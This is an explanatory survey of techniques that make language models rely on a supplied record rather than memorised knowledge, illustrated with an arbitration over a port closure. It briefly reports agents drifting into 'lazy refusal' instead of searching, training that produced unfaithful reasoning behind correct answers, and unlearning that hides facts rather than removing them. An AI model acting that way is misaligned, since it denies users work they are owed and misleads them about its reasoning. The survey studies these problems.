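Courts use the same method when a judge tells a jury to disregard something. Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski (*Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?*, 2005) gave sitting judges written cases, some of which included information the law forbids them to use. Judges who had read a settlement demand, a privileged conversation between lawyer and client, or an alleged rape victim's sexual history tended to decide differently from those who had not. But judges did disregard a confession that the police had obtained in violation of the defendant's right to a lawyer, and they ignored what a search had found when deciding whether the police had good grounds for it. The second task is a date cutoff, because the judge must reason only from what the police knew before the search.

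Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006) combined 48 studies of mock jurors and found that forbidden evidence still affected verdicts after an instruction to disregard it, though less when the judge explained why. In an experiment by Kassin and Sommers (1997), mock jurors set aside a recorded confession when the judge called it barely audible, but it still influenced them somewhat when the police had obtained it illegally. People find it hardest to ignore evidence they believe to be true, which could include the press reports of a 6-day closure. Courts don't rely only on instructions, since they can also dismiss people who already know about the case during jury selection.

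## Decoding and training methods that strengthen reliance on the record

Instructing a model to set its knowledge aside leaves its weights and software unchanged. People who control the software or the weights can also change how the software picks each word, train the model to rely more on the record, or alter the model's activations while it writes.

### Running the model with and without the record

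Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, introduced context-aware decoding, in which the model computes the probability of every possible next word twice. In one run the prompt contains the record and the question, and in the other only the question, so the second run is a closed-book test repeated at every word. The software then picks the word from adjusted probabilities:

p_new ∝ p_with^(1+a) / p_without^a

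The sign ∝ means the software divides the results by their total so that they add up to 1. The number a sets the strength of the adjustment, and a = 0 gives ordinary decoding.

Suppose the record contains the notice of a 2-day closure, but the model gives "2 days" a probability of 0.4 and "6 days" 0.6. Without the record, the probabilities are 0.1 and 0.9. With a = 1, the score for "2 days" is 0.4² / 0.1 = 1.6 and for "6 days" it is 0.6² / 0.9 = 0.4. Dividing by the total of 2.0 gives 0.8 and 0.2, so "2 days" is now the more likely answer. Any a above about 0.23 would put "2 days" ahead.

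The method is meant to increase dependence on the record, because it boosts a word only if the record makes that word more likely. It does less to ensure that the record supports the answer, since a lawyer's passing remark that the port was shut "for most of a week" would also raise the probability of "6 days". In the silence variant it may have no effect, because the formula returns the ordinary probabilities if the contract and the receipt leave "6 days" as likely as before. It can strengthen an abstention only if reading the incomplete file has already made the model more inclined to abstain.

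Shi and colleagues used passages with a substituted answer, like those Longpre and colleagues devised. LLaMA-30B gave the passage's answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with a = 1. The gain was much smaller for the largest FLAN-T5 model, from 73.0% to 77.1%. That model had been trained to follow instructions, as nearly all current models have been.

### Side effects and later variants

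Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, tested the method on four later models with 7 to 13 billion weights and found that it hurt performance. On ordinary questions with a correct passage, Llama3-8B's score fell from 31.6% to 14.8%. On questions where the model's memory was wrong and the passage was right, the case the method was meant to improve, Qwen2.5-7B's score fell from 89.5% to 25.8%.

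The scores exaggerate some of this damage, because only an exact match counted as correct. When asked which country has the most pyramids, Llama3-8B with the adjustment copied a whole sentence about Sudan's pyramids instead of answering "Sudan". Other errors were real. Qwen2.5-7B shortened "Greenland shark" to "Greenland" and "Alexander Fleming" to "Alexander", and Mistral-7B produced rows of underscores and scraps of website boilerplate.

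The formula causes these errors when it divides by a very small number. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this can promote a word to which the model gives a low probability. In the port example, a stray word with a probability of 0.001 with the record and 0.000001 without it would score 0.001² / 0.000001 = 1.0, which is higher than the score for "6 days" and close to the score for "2 days". The usual safeguard is to consider only words that are reasonably likely when the model has the record.

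*Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) also estimates that running the model twice doubles the computation of ordinary use. The overhead should be smaller for a file of three thousand documents, because only one of the runs has to read them. The method also needs the model's probabilities, so customers whose provider returns only finished text cannot use it.

Later variants adjust the strength from word to word. AdaCAD sets a according to how much the two runs disagree, and CoCoA also uses the certainty of each run's predictions. AdaCAD did the least damage of the variants that always favour the passage, lowering Llama3-8B only to 28.3%. Jiang and colleagues' method, Adaptive Regime Routing, can also move the answer towards memory, because it favours the run with the higher top probability. The table applies three of these methods to the port example.

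| Method | "2 days" | "6 days" |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| Context-aware decoding, a = 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| AdaCAD | 0.44 | 0.56 |
| Adaptive Regime Routing | 0.36 | 0.64 |

AdaCAD barely changes the answer because the two runs differ by only about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Adaptive Regime Routing makes the answer worse because the model has more confidence in its remembered answer (0.9) than in any answer it gives with the notice in the prompt (0.6). Jiang and colleagues intend this behaviour, since they designed the method to protect correct knowledge from false documents. It raised the share of cases in which a model kept a correct remembered answer when given a false passage from about 5% or less to between 16% and 33%, and on a closed record all of those cases would be leakage.

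Their experiments also varied the strength of context-aware decoding continuously. When memory was wrong and the passage right, the models did best at about the ordinary setting and worse at higher strengths. So for plainly stated facts, context-aware decoding adds little to models that already copy what they read.

### Training on texts that contradict memory

*Context-DPO*, whose test questions appeared earlier as ConFiQA, trains the model instead of adjusting its output. Each training example has a text with altered facts, a question and two prepared answers. In one text, the English footballer Bobby Moore is American and Željko Komšić is president of the United States. The question is who is head of state of Moore's country. The reasoning in the "faithful" answer leads to Komšić, and the reasoning in the "stubborn" answer leads to Charles III.

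Training uses direct preference optimisation, or DPO, which adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = −log σ( β [ log(π(y_f | x) / π₀(y_f | x)) − log(π(y_s | x) / π₀(y_s | x)) ] )

Here x is the text and question, y_f is the faithful answer, and y_s is the stubborn one. π is the probability the model gives to an answer during training, and π₀ is the probability it gave before training. The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far the model may drift from its starting point. The loss falls when the faithful answer becomes more likely than it was before training and the stubborn one less likely. In the late-delivery example, the faithful answer would excuse 2 days and the stubborn one all 5.

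On questions with one altered fact, direct preference optimization (DPO) raised the rate at which Qwen2-7B gave the text's answer from 24% to 74%. DPO trained the model on pairs of answers, one faithful to the text and one that kept to the model's prior knowledge. Training on the faithful answers alone reached only 25%. A prompt that asked for a narrator's opinion reached 58%, so a change in wording could achieve much of the gain, but DPO had the best result on all four models. On chains of several altered facts, DPO raised Qwen2-7B's rate from 10% to 55%.

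The gains carried over to other data. On passages from Natural Questions with a substituted answer, Qwen2-7B rose from 55% to 93%, and all four models also became better at applying corrections that a user stated in the prompt. These tests involve the same kind of conflict as the training, though. Because the altered answers cannot come from memory, the results show that the models' answers depend on the supplied text as well as being supported by it. The models' scores on TruthfulQA, a test of factual accuracy without documents, changed by at most 2.2 points, so their factual knowledge is still in the weights.

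The model learns to choose the text over its memory, but because the text in every training example contains an answer, it has no chance to learn that a text may not contain one. It could also learn a cruder rule, such as preferring the less familiar answer, which would work badly in the agreement variant.

*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) broadens the training examples by pairing the same two answers with four kinds of prompt (misleading, clean, correct and irrelevant). This should keep the model from learning to always follow or always reject the text, but the training prefers the true answer even when the text is misleading. Someone training a model for closed records could use the same mix of prompts but would have to prefer the answer the text supports when the text is misleading.

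### Rewarding answers and abstentions

Researchers mostly use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to abstain. In a common form called GRPO, the model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely. Rewarding only correct answers encourages guessing, so Gui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *FaithRL*, and Zhang and colleagues, who created PFaithBench, used rules that also score abstentions.

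| Documents | The model | Reward in FaithRL | Reward in Zhang and colleagues' training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient | answers correctly | +y₀ | +1 |
| Sufficient | answers wrongly | −x₀ | 0 |
| Sufficient | abstains | 0 | −1 |
| Insufficient | abstains | +y₀ | +1 |
| Insufficient | answers, even truthfully | −x₀ | −1 |

In FaithRL, x₀ and y₀ are the shares of correct and wrong answers the model gave before training. Llama-3.1-8B started with 54% correct and 33% wrong on questions from the dataset used for training. A correct answer would then earn 0.33 and a wrong one would cost 0.54. When the documents are sufficient, answering beats abstaining only if the chance of being right exceeds

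x₀ / (x₀ + y₀) = 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.33) ≈ 62%

That threshold comes from the model's earlier error rate and is unrelated to any legal standard. In common-law countries, a party to a civil case usually has to show only that a fact is more likely than not to be true. A model trained this way might call a closure unproven when an arbitrator would find it proven.

When the documents are sufficient, the rules of Zhang and colleagues instead penalise a wrong answer less than an abstention. They also tried penalising the two equally, with similar overall results.

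### Checking each step during training

Gui and colleagues also score the reasoning. During training, a second model checks whether each step uses only facts from the evidence the question requires. If an answer scores above its group's average, training reinforces only the supported steps, and if it scores below, training penalises only the unsupported ones. If a draft award reached the right sum partly by assuming that "storms usually close this port for a week", training would not reinforce that sentence.

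The share of Qwen2.5-7B's steps that were supported rose from 51% to 83% during training, but it did not meaningfully improve under ordinary GRPO. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) reports that GRPO that rewarded only outcomes increased unfaithful reasoning behind correct answers in small models. A tool could therefore become more accurate while its written reasons became less reliable.

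The final answers improved too. Averaged over three sets of questions, Llama-3.1-8B gave wrong or unsupported answers to 9.8% of questions after FaithRL, 16.1% after GRPO and 30.4% with prompting alone. Training used only one of the three sets, so the gain extends to new questions. But in the other two, the researchers created the unanswerable questions by deleting one necessary document, which is a fairly simple way for a record to be incomplete. FaithRL also did better than GRPO on school maths problems, but those involve no documents. It took about 14% more computing time than GRPO and needs training data with the required evidence marked.

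The checker tests only whether the record supports an answer, so if the notice says 6 days, an answer of 6 passes even if the model produced it from memory. The questions with a deleted document push the model somewhat toward relying on the record, because it has to recognize when the evidence is missing.

*Why2Speak* (2026) trained a model that decides whether to intervene in a situation, and gave it a bonus if its behaviour passed a test of dependence based on counterfactual changes. Measured dependence was 0.126 before training, 0.046 after training for accuracy alone and 0.080 with the bonus, so the bonus did not raise dependence above its starting level. The differences were modest, and the task is very different from drafting awards.

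### Why the two kinds of text must match

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether models learn to judge the evidence at all. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on sufficient and insufficient texts in three arrangements. One arrangement paired each question with both versions of its text. The other two took the sufficient texts from one dataset and the insufficient texts from another. The table shows results on new questions, using the PFaithBench measures.

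| Training texts | Multi-hop over-answering | Multi-hop over-abstention | Multi-hop decision accuracy | Single-passage decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 56.6% | 6.5% | 37.7% | 49.9% |
| Paired | 18.1% | 10.6% | 71.5% | 79.1% |
| Sufficient multi-hop, insufficient single-passage | 63.4% | 2.6% | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| Sufficient single-passage, insufficient multi-hop | 3.3% | 95.6% | 2.7% | 16.0% |

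With the datasets split, the model learned to recognise the dataset. In the last row, every insufficient text in training was multi-hop, so the model abstained on nearly all multi-hop questions, even when the evidence was present, and answered 83% of the single-passage questions whose evidence was missing. Qwen3-4B did not collapse in this way. Split datasets improved its result on multi-hop questions from 44% to between 56% and 58%, but paired texts raised it to 69%.

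A developer could easily make this mistake with case files. If all the incomplete files in the training data came from shipping disputes and all the complete ones from construction disputes, the model might learn to find the facts unproven whenever a case involves a ship. In the late delivery case, it would then report that the length of the closure was not established, even though the port authority's notice was in the file.

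Zhang and colleagues kept the ConFiQA questions out of training, so these questions test the model on different material. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in deciding whether to answer rose from 51% to 80% on texts with true facts and from 42% to 70% on texts with altered facts. But when an altered text contained the answer, the model gave that answer only 47% of the time, up from 30%. The paired training had included no texts that contradicted the model's memory, so a developer would probably need to add such examples.

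### Too many answers or too many abstentions

The proportions of the two kinds of text also matter. Zhang and colleagues varied the share of training examples in which the text contained the answer. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on multi-hop questions and measured leakage as in PFaithBench.

| Share of examples with the answer | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Leakage | Decision accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
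| 0% | 10.5% | 84.7% | 0.0% | 10.9% |
| 25% | 28.8% | 12.1% | 9.1% | 60.6% |
| 50% | 17.8% | 13.6% | 10.4% | 69.1% |
| 75% | 36.1% | 5.9% | 18.5% | 58.5% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 52.8% | 0.4% |

A model trained only on answerable questions stops abstaining altogether, and more than half of the answers it gives without evidence are correct. Training only on unanswerable questions removes leakage by making the model useless. An even split of the two works best but still leaves leakage at 10.4%, which is over half of the remaining over-answering. Some of those answers are probably lucky guesses, since some questions in the data ask the model to compare two things.

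In the late-delivery case, answering too often favours the supplier, and abstaining too often favours the buyer. An even split gives the best overall accuracy on a benchmark, but the remaining errors may still favour one side in real disputes.

A model with a searchable file can also abstain too early. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) points out that abstaining is easier than searching over many steps, so agents drift towards "lazy refusal". Its training method gives a smaller reward for abstaining on questions the model can probably answer. It also lowers that reward when the model abstains too often during training and raises it when the model abstains too rarely. Without such a correction, a tool might search three thousand documents once, fail to find the port notice, and apply the burden of proof against the supplier.

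Zhang and colleagues conclude that their training left general ability intact, and most of their tests support this. After paired training, Llama-3.1-8B solved 38% of one set of maths problems, up from 33%, and followed instructions about as well as before. But Qwen3-4B's score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 34.9% to 31.0%. The score fell equally far when the model was trained only to abstain and rose slightly when it was trained only to answer. A model taught to say "I don't know" when documents are missing may also say it in an exam that supplies none. That would matter little for a tool that only reads case files, but a developer of a general assistant might not accept it.

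### Steering the activations

Minder and colleagues found a direction in a model's activations that carries the choice between text and memory. Lou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, use a similar direction as a remedy that needs no training. They collect pairs of prompts, such as the question "What is the capital of France?" alone and the same question after a sentence saying that the capital is Lyon. They keep the questions that the model answers correctly by itself but with the false answer after the sentence. Then they find the layer where the average activations of the two groups point in the most different directions, and subtract one average from the other. When the model runs, the software changes the activations h at the last token of the prompt to

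h′ = h + αv

where v is that difference. It points from the text towards memory, so a negative α steers the model towards the record.

On passages with substituted answers, steering raised the share of answers taken from the passage from 36.7% to 56.0% for Qwen3-8B and from 49.4% to 55.5% for Llama-3.1-8B. Both models still departed from the passage more than 40% of the time. Two earlier steering methods did slightly better on Llama. Giving Llama stronger evidence in the prompt helped far more than steering did. With the strongest of four levels of evidence, it followed the text 73.5% of the time without steering and 74.8% with it.

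Lou and colleagues obtained the direction from simple factual conflicts, but it also improved the use of retrieved documents, long conversation histories and explicit rules, and they report that the control extends to larger models. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) adjusts a few separate features in the activations instead of one direction. Settings chosen on two simple datasets also worked on FaithEval's longer counterfactual texts. In code generation, *That's Deprecated!* (2025) found that success varied with the task and with which source the researchers steered towards.

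*TASK Memory* (2026) argues that a constant push towards the prompt also makes a model give too much weight to irrelevant notes. This is a drawback in a large file, where most documents are irrelevant to any one question. The paper proposes deciding, for each note and each question, whether to push the model towards the text or hold it back. In the late delivery case, a constant push might make the model adopt a closure date from a letter about another port, so that its answer depended on the record but was not supported by it.

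It is also uncertain what steering changes in a model. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) distinguishes between an edit that gives the model a new value to work with and one that only makes a certain output more likely. The researchers trained models with 7 billion weights to update a running value step by step. They then changed the internal representation of one value but left the written text alone, and the models applied the next operation to the changed value. They caution that not every edit that changes behaviour works this way. The distinction would matter when an award requires arithmetic. If steering only makes the model more likely to write "2 days", the draft could quote the port notice correctly and still excuse all 5 days.

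## Removing or withholding the knowledge itself

Steering and training can make a model prefer the port notice, but the 6-day figure from the press reports remains in its weights. Developers can try to delete a fact from a trained model, or train a model that never learns it and so cannot leak it. An operator who can do neither can mask the names and dates in the record so that the model does not connect the record with anything it learned in training.

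### How unlearning works

Unlearning starts with two collections of text. The forget set holds what the model should lose, such as the press reports of the closure, and the retain set holds a sample of what it should keep. Ideally, the result is the model that the same training would have produced without the forget set. Retraining from scratch would achieve this but usually takes too much computation, so most unlearning methods adjust the existing weights.

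The most direct method partly reverses training. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a number that is high when the model gives the actual text a low probability. Unlearning raises the loss on the forget set and keeps it low on the retain set by minimising

L(θ) = −L_forget(θ) + λ L_retain(θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and λ sets how much the retained knowledge counts. A training step shifts the weights to make "6" less probable in a sentence such as "the port reopened after 6 days" and to keep a retained passage probable. The formula does not specify what the model should write instead of "6", so the model may well invent another number.

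Preference methods treat the remembered answer as the rejected response, much as direct preference optimisation does, or train the model to reply "I don't know". A third family of methods pushes the model's activations on forget-set texts towards random values while keeping its activations on retained texts close to their original values. Later layers then receive little usable information about the forbidden subject.

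### How benchmarks test forgetting

To test unlearning, a researcher has to know exactly what the model learned from the data it is supposed to forget. TOFU, a widely used benchmark, therefore uses biographies of fictional authors, which no model can have read before. Researchers train a model on all the biographies, make it unlearn 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors, and then ask it questions about those authors. They also ask about the remaining fictional authors, real authors and general facts, to see what else the model lost.

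MUSE uses news articles and books to test whether a model can still reproduce the forgotten texts word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, and whether anyone can tell that they were once in its training data. It also measures the model's remaining abilities and how well a method works on larger forget sets and repeated unlearning requests.

### Erased or only hidden

A low score shows that a model no longer gives the answer to the prompts tested, but it may still hold the fact and give it in response to another prompt. Lopez-Lira and colleagues apply their argument about instructions to unlearning. Unless someone examines what the procedure removed, the model's outputs cannot show whether it forgot the fact or learned to hide it.

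Tests from 2026 suggest that common unlearning methods mostly hide facts rather than remove them. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports an experiment in which Llama 2 unlearned some of TOFU's fictional authors and then trained on the same facts again. After several standard methods, including raising the loss, the model relearned the facts quickly. Any model can learn facts it is trained on, but fast relearning suggests that the facts were still stored. The paper's own method slowed the relearning but did not match a model retrained without the facts.

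Some models recover unlearned facts without any new training. Operators often make a model cheaper to run through quantization, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) explains that unlearning may move a weight only slightly, and if the old and new values round to the same number, quantization undoes the change. An operator trying to save money could therefore bring back the 6 days by accident.

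Newer methods resist this better. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) presents a method that searches for weights at which small changes do not restore the facts, and reports much more durable forgetting on MUSE. The method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) had mixed results under heavy compression, as its score for remembered facts rose by about 9 points to 29 on news and fell by about 5 points to 25 on books. Forgetting that survives compression is useful, but it does not prove that the facts are gone.

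### Forgotten facts in the reasoning trace

A reasoning model can also reveal a fact in its trace before it answers. R-TOFU, a version of TOFU for such models, found that a model could state facts it was supposed to have forgotten in its trace and then give an evasive final answer. In the late-delivery case, a 6 in the trace could affect the calculation even if the award never mentioned it.

*REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) intervenes while the model is writing. A small classifier reads the trace one sentence at a time, along with the prompt and up to two earlier sentences, and judges whether the sentence reveals anything from the forget set. If it does, the software cuts the trace off just before that sentence and adds a short sequence of learned numbers. These enter the model as words would but correspond to no words, and they are tuned to lead the model towards a refusal. The model then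 writes the rest again. The process repeats up to three times, and the software also checks the final answer.

The table gives results for a reasoning model with 8 billion weights, asked about the 10% of authors it was meant to forget. The forgetting scores run from 0 to 1, and 1 means no forgotten fact appeared. The model scored 0.79 on other knowledge before unlearning. The "Collapse" column gives the share of non-leaking responses that were incoherent.

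| Method | Forgetting in the answer | Forgetting in the trace | Other knowledge | Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising the loss | 0.19 | 0.30 | 0.77 | 4% |
| Training on "I don't know" | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.66 | 18% |
| Redirecting activations (R²MU) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 99% |
| REDaCT | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0% |

Raising the loss preserved other knowledge mainly because it removed little. R²MU, which redirects the activations of reasoning models, hid the facts by making the model unable to finish a sentence about them. REDaCT coherently refused all 400 questions and increased response time by about 6%. It also kept forgotten facts out of every answer to indirect questions, although up to 7% of its responses to those questions collapsed.

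These results come from two models, with 7 and 8 billion weights, and one set of fictional biographies. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the classifier's training sentences and also did most of the grading, which may have favoured REDaCT. The method leaves the weights unchanged, so anyone who runs the model without the filter gets the facts back, and Maccoby and Wang therefore describe it as mitigation rather than deletion.

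A filter of this kind could also suppress facts that are in the record, because the classifier learns to recognise forbidden content regardless of its source. In the agreement variant, where the port notice itself gives 6 days, it might flag a correct reading of the notice and steer the model towards "I don't know". The supplier would then lose although it had proved its case. Maccoby and Wang did not test questions with documents. A classifier that also compared each sentence with the record might avoid the problem.

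### Forgetting with two small models

Merchant and Levy (2025), in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias*, also leave the large model's weights alone. They train two small models, one on the material to forget and one on material to keep, and use the difference between them to correct the large model's word probabilities:

p_new ∝ P × (q / p)^α

P is the large model's probability for a word, p is the probability from the small model trained on the forbidden material, and q is the probability from the small model trained without it. The number α sets the strength of the correction. Suppose the large model gives "6 days" a probability of 0.6 and "2 days" 0.4. The small model trained on the press reports gives them 0.8 and 0.2, and the small model trained without the reports gives each 0.5. With α = 1, the score for "6 days" is 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.375 and the score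 for "2 days" is 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.0. Dividing each score by their total gives "2 days" a probability of 0.73.

The formula resembles context-aware decoding, but it steers the model away from particular facts instead of towards the record. On MUSE's news articles it matched or beat earlier methods. It also made Gemma 3, a Google model with 27 billion weights, name far fewer of the company takeovers it had memorised. Formatting can disrupt the method, because if the small models predict a different start to a list from the one the large model writes, the difference between the small models' predictions becomes noise.

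Tables of three-word sequences also worked well in place of small neural networks and added almost no computation at run time. However, such a table uses only the two preceding words. After "closed for" it would make "6" less likely regardless of the number in the port notice. A stricter version forbids the most affected words altogether, so the draft might be unable to quote a notice of 6 days.

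### Why unlearning fits a single case badly

Each of these methods needs a forget set. To prepare one for the late delivery, somebody would have to search for the press reports, which are the very evidence the closed record excludes, so that person should not be the arbitrator. They would also have to think of everything else the model might know about the supplier, the buyer, the ship and the port, and the model would retain any fact they missed.

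The list also changes with each case. The 6-day closure is forbidden here, but in another dispute about the same storm it may be the central finding in a document both parties accept. An operator would need a separate model, or at least a separate filter, for each case. Unlearning suits prohibitions that stay the same, such as a person's request to delete their data or a publisher's claim over a book.

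A date cutoff is somewhat easier, because the date defines the forget set and one version of the model can serve many questions. Merchant and Levy designed their method for this purpose, but it still requires enough text from after the date to cover what the large model learned from that period.

### Models that never learn the names

The knowledge that a closed record is meant to exclude is mostly about particular people, companies and places. In *Knowledgeless Language Models*, Cohen, Lechtenbörger and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent a model from acquiring it at all. Before the main training, software replaced the names in the text with placeholders that show their type, such as PERSON184 for a person. A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but placeholders in different documents were unrelated. The software left numbers and dates unchanged.

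From a newspaper report on the storm in the late-delivery case, such a model would therefore learn that a port in some city closed for 6 days, but not which port. It could still learn that ports often close for about a week after a storm. The method removes facts about named matters but leaves general expertise in place, which is close to the separation that record-bound reasoning requires.

When the model is used, software replaces the names in the question and the documents, the model answers in placeholders, and the software restores the names. For every knowledgeless model, Cohen and colleagues trained an ordinary one with the same design, amount of text and settings, so only the names differed. The models had between 135 million and 3 billion weights and were trained on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens.

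The table compares one pair of models with 1.7 billion weights, trained on 10 billion tokens. LAMA and SQuAD are collections of factual questions. For the Natural Questions and TriviaQA sets, the researchers supplied the five best search results from Wikipedia.

| Test | Ordinary model | Knowledgeless model |
|---|---|---|
| LAMA, closed-book | 27.3 | 2.1 |
| SQuAD, closed-book | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| LAMA, with the relevant text | 36.6 | 42.4 |
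| SQuAD, with the relevant text | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions, with search results | 35.7 | 44.9 |
| TriviaQA, with search results | 52.8 | 63.4 |

The knowledgeless model had almost no factual recall, but it used evidence better than the ordinary one. It also abstained more often on Natural Questions when given search results (19% of cases against 11%). When the models could choose whether to search, the knowledgeless one searched more often (56% against 41%) and gave fewer unsupported answers (13.2% against 21.5%), though it still guessed sometimes even without its memory.

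Cohen and colleagues tested whether any disturbance of the training text would have the same effect. Hiding random words, hiding whole phrases, and swapping names at random raised the score on Natural Questions only to between 36.9 and 38.1. But the type labels may have helped. For a "who" question about a passage with two placeholders marked PERSON, the model has few candidates to choose from. When the researchers gave a knowledgeless model the real names on a fact-checking test, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6, so it did not depend heavily on the placeholders there. They published no such comparison for Natural Questions.

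Leading models train on trillions of tokens, and it is unknown whether the effect would hold at that scale. The models in the study were so small that the researchers also trained them further on examples of each task before testing. The results therefore describe specialised question-answerers, and an assistant that can read a contract and draft an award on request would need much more.

Some knowledge also gets through. Cohen and colleagues checked 50 documents by hand and estimate that the software missed 10–13% of the names. A description such as "the 44th President" can also identify someone without a name. The near-zero scores in the closed-book tests suggest that little of this knowledge was usable, but those tests use fixed-form questions about well-known facts.

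Converting an existing model does not work nearly as well. Further training an ordinary model on text without names lowered its average closed-book score only from 34.1 to 28.5, while a model trained without names from the start scored 2.9. A model trained from the start with only half of the names hidden scored 20.9. A developer who wanted a drafting tool without this knowledge would have to train a new model from scratch.

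### Models that stop at a date

To get forecasts as of a past date, a developer can leave all later text out of the training data instead of removing names. Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, trained a model on web pages in order of publication and saved a copy at the end of each year from 2013 to 2024. The 2015 copy was trained only on pages dated 2015 or earlier in the researchers' data. Their largest model has 4 billion weights and was trained on a trillion tokens.

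Kelly and colleagues conclude that such a model sacrifices very little, which is fair on some tests but not others. The 2024 copy scored 72.2% at choosing the sensible continuation of a passage, compared with 76.0% for Gemma-3-4B, an ordinary model of similar size. But it scored 54.4% against 81.8% on easy school science questions, and averaged 58.1% against 69.2% over seven tests. Both models are small by current standards, so a researcher who needs a leading model's judgement about 2015 still has no substitute free of later knowledge.

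*DatedGPT* (2026) tests how well language models predict share returns from news, comparing versions trained only on text from before each test year with versions trained on text up to 2024. Most of the later versions did better on past years. For Kelly and colleagues' model, the return per unit of risk rose from 3.37 to 3.52. Hindsight may not explain all of the improvement, because when a model is trained year by year, its later versions have also been trained on more text.

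Later text is hard to exclude, even from old books. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion weights, on 54 billion tokens of English from 1700 to 1913. They removed the library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes that modern archivists had added to the books. When they later trained the model to follow instructions, they built every reply from the words of a pre-1913 source to keep out modern models' phrasing.

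They then asked the model about historical events on both sides of the cutoff. An answer passed a relaxed test if it gave some correct information beyond the question, and a strict test if it also gave the right year. One version of TypewriterLM passed the strict test for 0.1% of later events and the relaxed test for 0.6%. These rates are low partly because that version recalled little, passing the relaxed test for only 20% of events before 1913. Talkie-1930, a larger model with a 1930 cutoff, is better evidence that a cutoff can keep out later knowledge, because it passed the relaxed test for 53% of earlier events and 0.9% of later ones. But Luo and colleagues note that it could name the US president in 1936.

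Two of TypewriterLM's leaks concerned the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Luo and colleagues traced both to journals and other series that began before 1913. The library catalogue listed every volume under the year the series started, so later volumes passed the date filter.

In arbitration, an operator can use a cheaper version of this approach by keeping an older downloadable model whose training data ended before the storm. Such a model cannot have been trained on the press reports, but it would still have knowledge of the port's earlier history and the parties' reputations. The operator would also have to check the cutoff because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a model's knowledge can end on a different date from the one its developer reports.

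### Masking the record

Masking needs no new model and no access to weights. Software replaces the identifying details in the file, an ordinary model drafts the award about SUPPLIER_1 and PORT_1, and the software then restores the names. The model receives only placeholders, as a knowledgeless model does, but its weights still hold information about the real port, and it may infer which port the file describes.

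Models are often good at identifying the source of anonymised text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o transcripts of earnings calls with the names, numbers, places and dates removed. It identified the company in every call by Apple, Meta and Microsoft. It also identified the company, quarter and year of a call by the furniture maker Ethan Allen, from a text that mentioned little more than production delays, design centres and a large order.

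*Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2026 test that gave models fewer clues. The test masked company names, people, dates and price movements in financial news. In each of 400 cases, a model had to pick the right company from four in the same industry with similar size and news coverage. Commercial models were right in 62% to 74% of cases, and one model with downloadable weights in 32%. Guessing based only on how often each company appeared in the news would have been right in 28%.

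In Dehkordi and colleagues' study, recognising a company did not necessarily mean remembering what happened next. Restoring the names did not improve the predictions of the model that recognised companies best, and the model that barely recognised any showed the same overall pattern of results. The researchers do not regard this as a test of memorisation, and they plan to run one on news published after the models' release.

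Some masking works better. In Engelberg and colleagues' "entity neutering", one model repeatedly masks and paraphrases a text until another model can't name the company. An abstract on the Universidad de Chile's website reports that ChatGPT and other models identified the companies in more than 500,000 news articles treated this way no better than chance. But when Lopez-Lira and colleagues used the same approach on the Ethan Allen transcript, GPT-4o still recognised it. This may be because the transcript is longer than a typical news article and holds more clues, but the abstract also reports success with longer texts.

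The risk of re-identification also depends on the kind of material. In *From Knowing to Doing* (2026), attackers recovered both the share and the date from masked trading data at most 1.5% of the time, presumably because prices contain few distinctive details. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes a study that found a low risk of re-identification for well-anonymised Swiss court decisions, though it warned that later models might identify more of them. Stories about individuals are easier to identify. In *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), open-weight models identified 15–28% of anonymised interview transcripts without web search.

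A case file is closer to an interview than to a table of prices because it describes a storm, a ship, a cargo and a sequence of events. A model trained on press coverage of those events may recognise them even when the port's name is masked. Masking is therefore likely to work best for obscure disputes, about which a model has little knowledge anyway, and worst for those that made the news.

### What masking removes

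Masking also removes things the decision-maker needs. In the late delivery, replacing every number with a placeholder would make the award impossible to calculate. The durations and the intervals between dates have to stay, and software can preserve the intervals by moving every date by the same number of days. But "closed for 2 days, ship 5 days late" is itself a clue to what the masking hides. Placeholders must also be consistent across the file, or a model may treat "North Quay" in the receipt and "the north terminal" in the notice as different places.

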